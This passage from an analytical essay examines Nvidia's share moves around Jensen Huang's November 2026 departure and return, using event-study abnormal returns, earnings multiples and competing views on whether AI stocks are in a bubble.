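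Shares fell by only 1% on average on the day a superstar chief executive's departure became public, and over the next three years they did about as well as those of similar companies. The fall was about 3% if the superstar left the company completely, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary chief executive. Apple's shares beat the market by 0.9% on the first trading day after Steve Jobs resigned in August 2011 with a successor ready. They fell by 2.3% when he died that October.

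Only 13 of the 204 departures were sudden, and the average fall in those cases was 2% to 5%. Nvidia's 4.3% fall on 12 November was ordinary for this group. Ofir pointed out that most of Nvidia's decline came later, after the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. She thought the rally partly reflected his return, but also the end of uncertainty and perhaps the government's involvement.

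Dismissals have had similar effects. According to Tiarsmith's *Jensen Huang Just Resigned From Nvidia* (2026), a 2021 study of 187 forced departures found that shares fell by 3.4% around the news if the company had been beating the market. Three years later, the typical company in this group was 13 percentage points behind the market. Hewlett-Packard did much worse, losing nearly 29% of its share price in the year after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, left in 2010, according to CBS News' *Nvidia could struggle to regain investor trust, other CEO scandals suggest* (2026).

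None of these averages is close to 24%, the discount that the 23 November rally seemed to imply. Huang may be exceptional, and 13 sudden departures are a small sample. Still, the 31% rise needs a special explanation, unlike the 4.3% fall.

### Applying the method to Nvidia

The table compares Nvidia with the S&P 500, assuming first that the stock normally moves as much as the market (a beta of 1) and then that it moves twice as much (a beta of 2). Both betas are illustrative, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

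| Period | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return, beta 1 | Abnormal return, beta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | −4.3% | −0.35% | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| 9 to 13 November | −12.75% | +2.5% | −15.3 | −17.8 |
| 16 to 20 November | −22.9% | −8.6% | −14.3 | −5.7 |
| 23 November | +31.5% | +4.7% | +26.8 | +22.0 |

Nvidia fell alone in the first week, whichever beta is used. AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 18% that week, according to *Jensen Huang and the founder put* (d'Assier, 2026). Both stood to win Nvidia's customers, so measuring Nvidia against them would exaggerate its fall.

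AI shares fell together in the second week. The market explains three-quarters of Nvidia's fall with a beta of 2, but little more than a third with a beta of 1. Other news would also have hurt Nvidia even if Huang had never left. On 16 November the US government restricted the renting of American chips to Chinese companies (Patience, 2026, *No Leather Jacket Required*). Press estimates of suspected chip sales to China through companies linked to the Megaspeed executive rose from $4.8 billion to $12 billion within a week (Zitron, 2026, *The NVIDIA Bubble*).

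The S&P 500 includes Nvidia, so comparing the two slightly understates the gap between Nvidia and other companies. If Nvidia has a weight *w* in the index, the gap between Nvidia and the index is (1 − *w*) times the gap between Nvidia and the other companies. At the illustrative weight of 8%, the first week's gap of 15.3 points would be 16.6 with Nvidia excluded from the index. The correction may be smaller, because Baker puts the whole American stock market at close to $80 trillion, which would make Nvidia about 5% of it in mid-November. Nvidia's inclusion matters more for the rally on 23 November, when Nvidia alone would have supplied between a third and a half of the S&P 500's 4.7% gain. The index's rise is therefore poor evidence that the rest of the market depended on Huang.

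More fundamentally, an event study isolates what is specific to one company, whereas Baker's inference is about the whole boom. If Huang's departure had damaged every AI company equally, comparing Nvidia with the others would show no effect. A better test of Baker's first premise is how other AI shares moved on days with surprising news about Huang. Nvidia's rivals rose when he left and rose again when he returned, which is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation. By the morning of 24 November technology shares were falling again, and Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia*, thought the real threats to the boom came from the customers who buy the chips.

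### Did investors expect him back?

D'Assier suggests that investors now believe in a "founder put". After OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman and quickly brought him back in 2023, they may expect boards to reverse such decisions under pressure. This could explain why Nvidia's shares fell so little on 12 November, as investors would have been pricing in a temporary absence.

The later price moves don't fit this explanation. Suppose Nvidia is worth 24% less without Huang and his resignation was a complete surprise. The first-day fall of 4.3% then implies that investors saw about an 82% chance he would return. If they had believed the board when it ruled out his return on 17 November, that chance would have dropped to almost nothing and the shares should have lost about 20%. They lost 2.9% the next day. Nvidia had reported good results on the evening of the 17th, but those would have had to lift the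 shares by 22% to make up the difference. If investors did not believe the board, they should have kept expecting Huang back, and his return could not have surprised them enough to lift the shares by 31%.

D'Assier says that a broad rebound in chip shares would look the same as a founder put, and that one episode can't separate the two. Some evidence from a much shorter period suggests that investors valued Huang highly. *Jensen Huang Offered to Come Back and Nvidia Gained $90 Billion* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Nvidia gained about $90 billion, or 2.4% of its value, in the ten minutes after he offered to return on 17 November. That period is too short for much else to have affected the price. If the offer raised the chance of his return by ten percentage points, investors were valuing him at about 24% of the company. If it raised the chance by 40 points, the figure would be only 6%. Nobody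 knows which is closer to the truth, and Nvidia still closed slightly lower that day.

### Is Nvidia expensive?

The price swings show that investors changed their minds, but not whether the shares were overpriced before or after. Judging that requires comparing the price with the company's earnings. Nvidia earned $2.68 a share in the quarter to October, or $10.72 a year at that rate. On 20 November the shares cost $125.53, about 12 times those annualized earnings, and after the rally about 15 times.

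These multiples are low, and investors in November weren't paying for endless rapid growth. If investors want a 10% annual return and Nvidia could pay out all its earnings, a price of 12 times earnings would be fair with profits growing by about 1.5% a year forever, and a price of 15 times with growth of about 3.5%. Nvidia's profit had just doubled in a year.

But if customers are spending too much on data centres, as Bernstein argues, Nvidia's earnings may not last. The table compares the same two prices with what Nvidia would earn if it could sustain only part of its current earnings.

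| Share of current earnings that lasts | Multiple at $125.53 | Multiple at $165.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 15 |
| 75% | 16 | 21 |
| 50% | 23 | 31 |
| 25% | 47 | 62 |

The 50% row is plausible, because it would only return Nvidia's profits to their level of a year earlier. Investors often pay low multiples for a company whose profits they think have peaked. American housebuilders, for example, looked cheap relative to their earnings in 2005, shortly before building collapsed. Nvidia's low multiple is therefore good evidence that investors aren't paying absurd prices for small profits, but it is hardly evidence against a bubble in which customers are investing too much and Nvidia's profits are part of the excess.

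There is a similar disagreement about the whole market. Baker relies on the economist Robert Shiller's ratio, which compares share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years. It is about 40, close to its peak in 2000. Jason Furman objects that the ratio is based on past earnings, and profits have risen sharply. Baker replies that the market is expensive even on recent profits. With American shares worth about $80 trillion and after-tax corporate profits of $3.4 trillion last year, profits would have to rise by another 18% to bring the ratio of share value to annual profits down to 20, which he still considers high.

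Furman's own figures are more reassuring. The S&P 500 has risen by about 135% since the end of 2019 and its companies' earnings by about 125%, so investors are paying only about 4% more for each dollar of profit. Both men can be right about the numbers, because shares were already expensive by historical standards in 2019 and profits have grown unusually fast since. They disagree about whether those profits will last, and the November price swings don't help answer that question.

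### A bubble with or without Huang

On 17 November, the journalist Derek Thompson used Furman's figures in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson 2026). His first answer was "No!" Nvidia traded at about the same multiple of earnings as CVS, a pharmacy chain, while some dot-com companies had traded at several hundred times earnings. More than 95% of the optical fibre laid in the dot-com boom was unused by the early 2000s. By contrast, the price of renting an H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, had risen by more than 50% since December 2025.

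The rental price is probably his best evidence, because a four-year-old design should be getting cheaper to rent if chips lose value as quickly as sceptics fear. But the rental price and CoreWeave's full data centres show only that chips are scarce now, and customers may not be able to keep paying for them.

Thompson then said that the case for a bubble is not hard to make. He pointed to rising borrowing costs, signs of slower revenue growth at the AI laboratories and the election of politicians hostile to AI, which he thought could worsen the effects of Huang's exit. He also noted that an index of chipmakers had fallen about as far as Nvidia since October. If so, other chipmakers must have fallen further than Nvidia before the first week of the crisis, when Nvidia fell alone. Nvidia's loss over the whole period therefore looks much less like investors' judgment of Huang.

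The economist Stephen Roach expects a bust, for reasons unrelated to Huang. *More to the Story than Nvidia* (Roach, 2026), published two days after the reinstatement, cites a count of planned data centres that would cost $10 trillion by 2032. That is 3.6% of American GDP over the period, against an average of 1.1% for canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecoms. Roach concludes that construction on this scale "won't happen". He also expects the largest hyperscalers to spend more cash than they bring in during 2026, and notes that Alphabet's net borrowing rose from about $11 billion to more than $75 billion in the first nine months.

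Roach's argument is better evidence that the plans are unrealistic than that share prices are too high. Investors may not believe in the $10 trillion either. At 12 times earnings, Nvidia's shares were certainly not priced for its customers to carry out all their plans. Roach partly addresses this by describing a talk in which the Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent calculated the rise in productivity needed to justify share prices and found it unrealistically large. That is the right kind of test, but Roach gives no figures from it.

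He also warns that the seven largest technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, whereas internet companies made up only 6% of the market in February 2000. The comparison is rather unfair because the seven include Apple and Amazon, which make most of their money from things other than AI, and the 6% leaves out many of the large technology companies of 2000. The one-third share does show that many ordinary investors would lose money in a bust.

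Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, gave Huang a much larger role. In an interview reported in *AI bubble trouble* (Park, 2026), he suggested that Huang might have accidentally ended the circular financing that was propping up AI. On 17 November he wrote that Huang "is not coming back", reasoning that a board full of Huang's allies would not have let him go unless its inquiry had already found something serious. Huang returned six days later, and Kress had already said on the evening of the 17th that Nvidia would go on financing customers, so both predictions were wrong, or at least premature. Zitron's wider case against AI spending does not depend on them, but his mistake shows the risk of treating one executive's departure as the end of a boom.

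Dayen's view is easier to reconcile with the events. He describes Nvidia as the industry's bank. Customers in effect make deposits when they buy its chips, and Nvidia lends against them. If he is right, the important question is whether Nvidia keeps lending, and Huang matters only because he decides how much it lends.

Unlike a bank, which may fail if its depositors all ask for their money back at once, Nvidia can't suffer that kind of run, because its customers can't return their chips for a refund. It lends mostly out of its own profits, and its losses would come from many guarantees falling due together, much as an insurer's come from many claims after a hurricane. But its borrowers are as exposed as a bank's would be, because they need new credit every year.

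Nvidia might have reduced its lending even if Huang had never left. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huang himself had feared Nvidia could not keep up with its financial commitments, according to the notes to *Nvidia’s Crisis Could Herald an AI Collapse* (2026), a Tech Won't Save Us podcast with Zitron.
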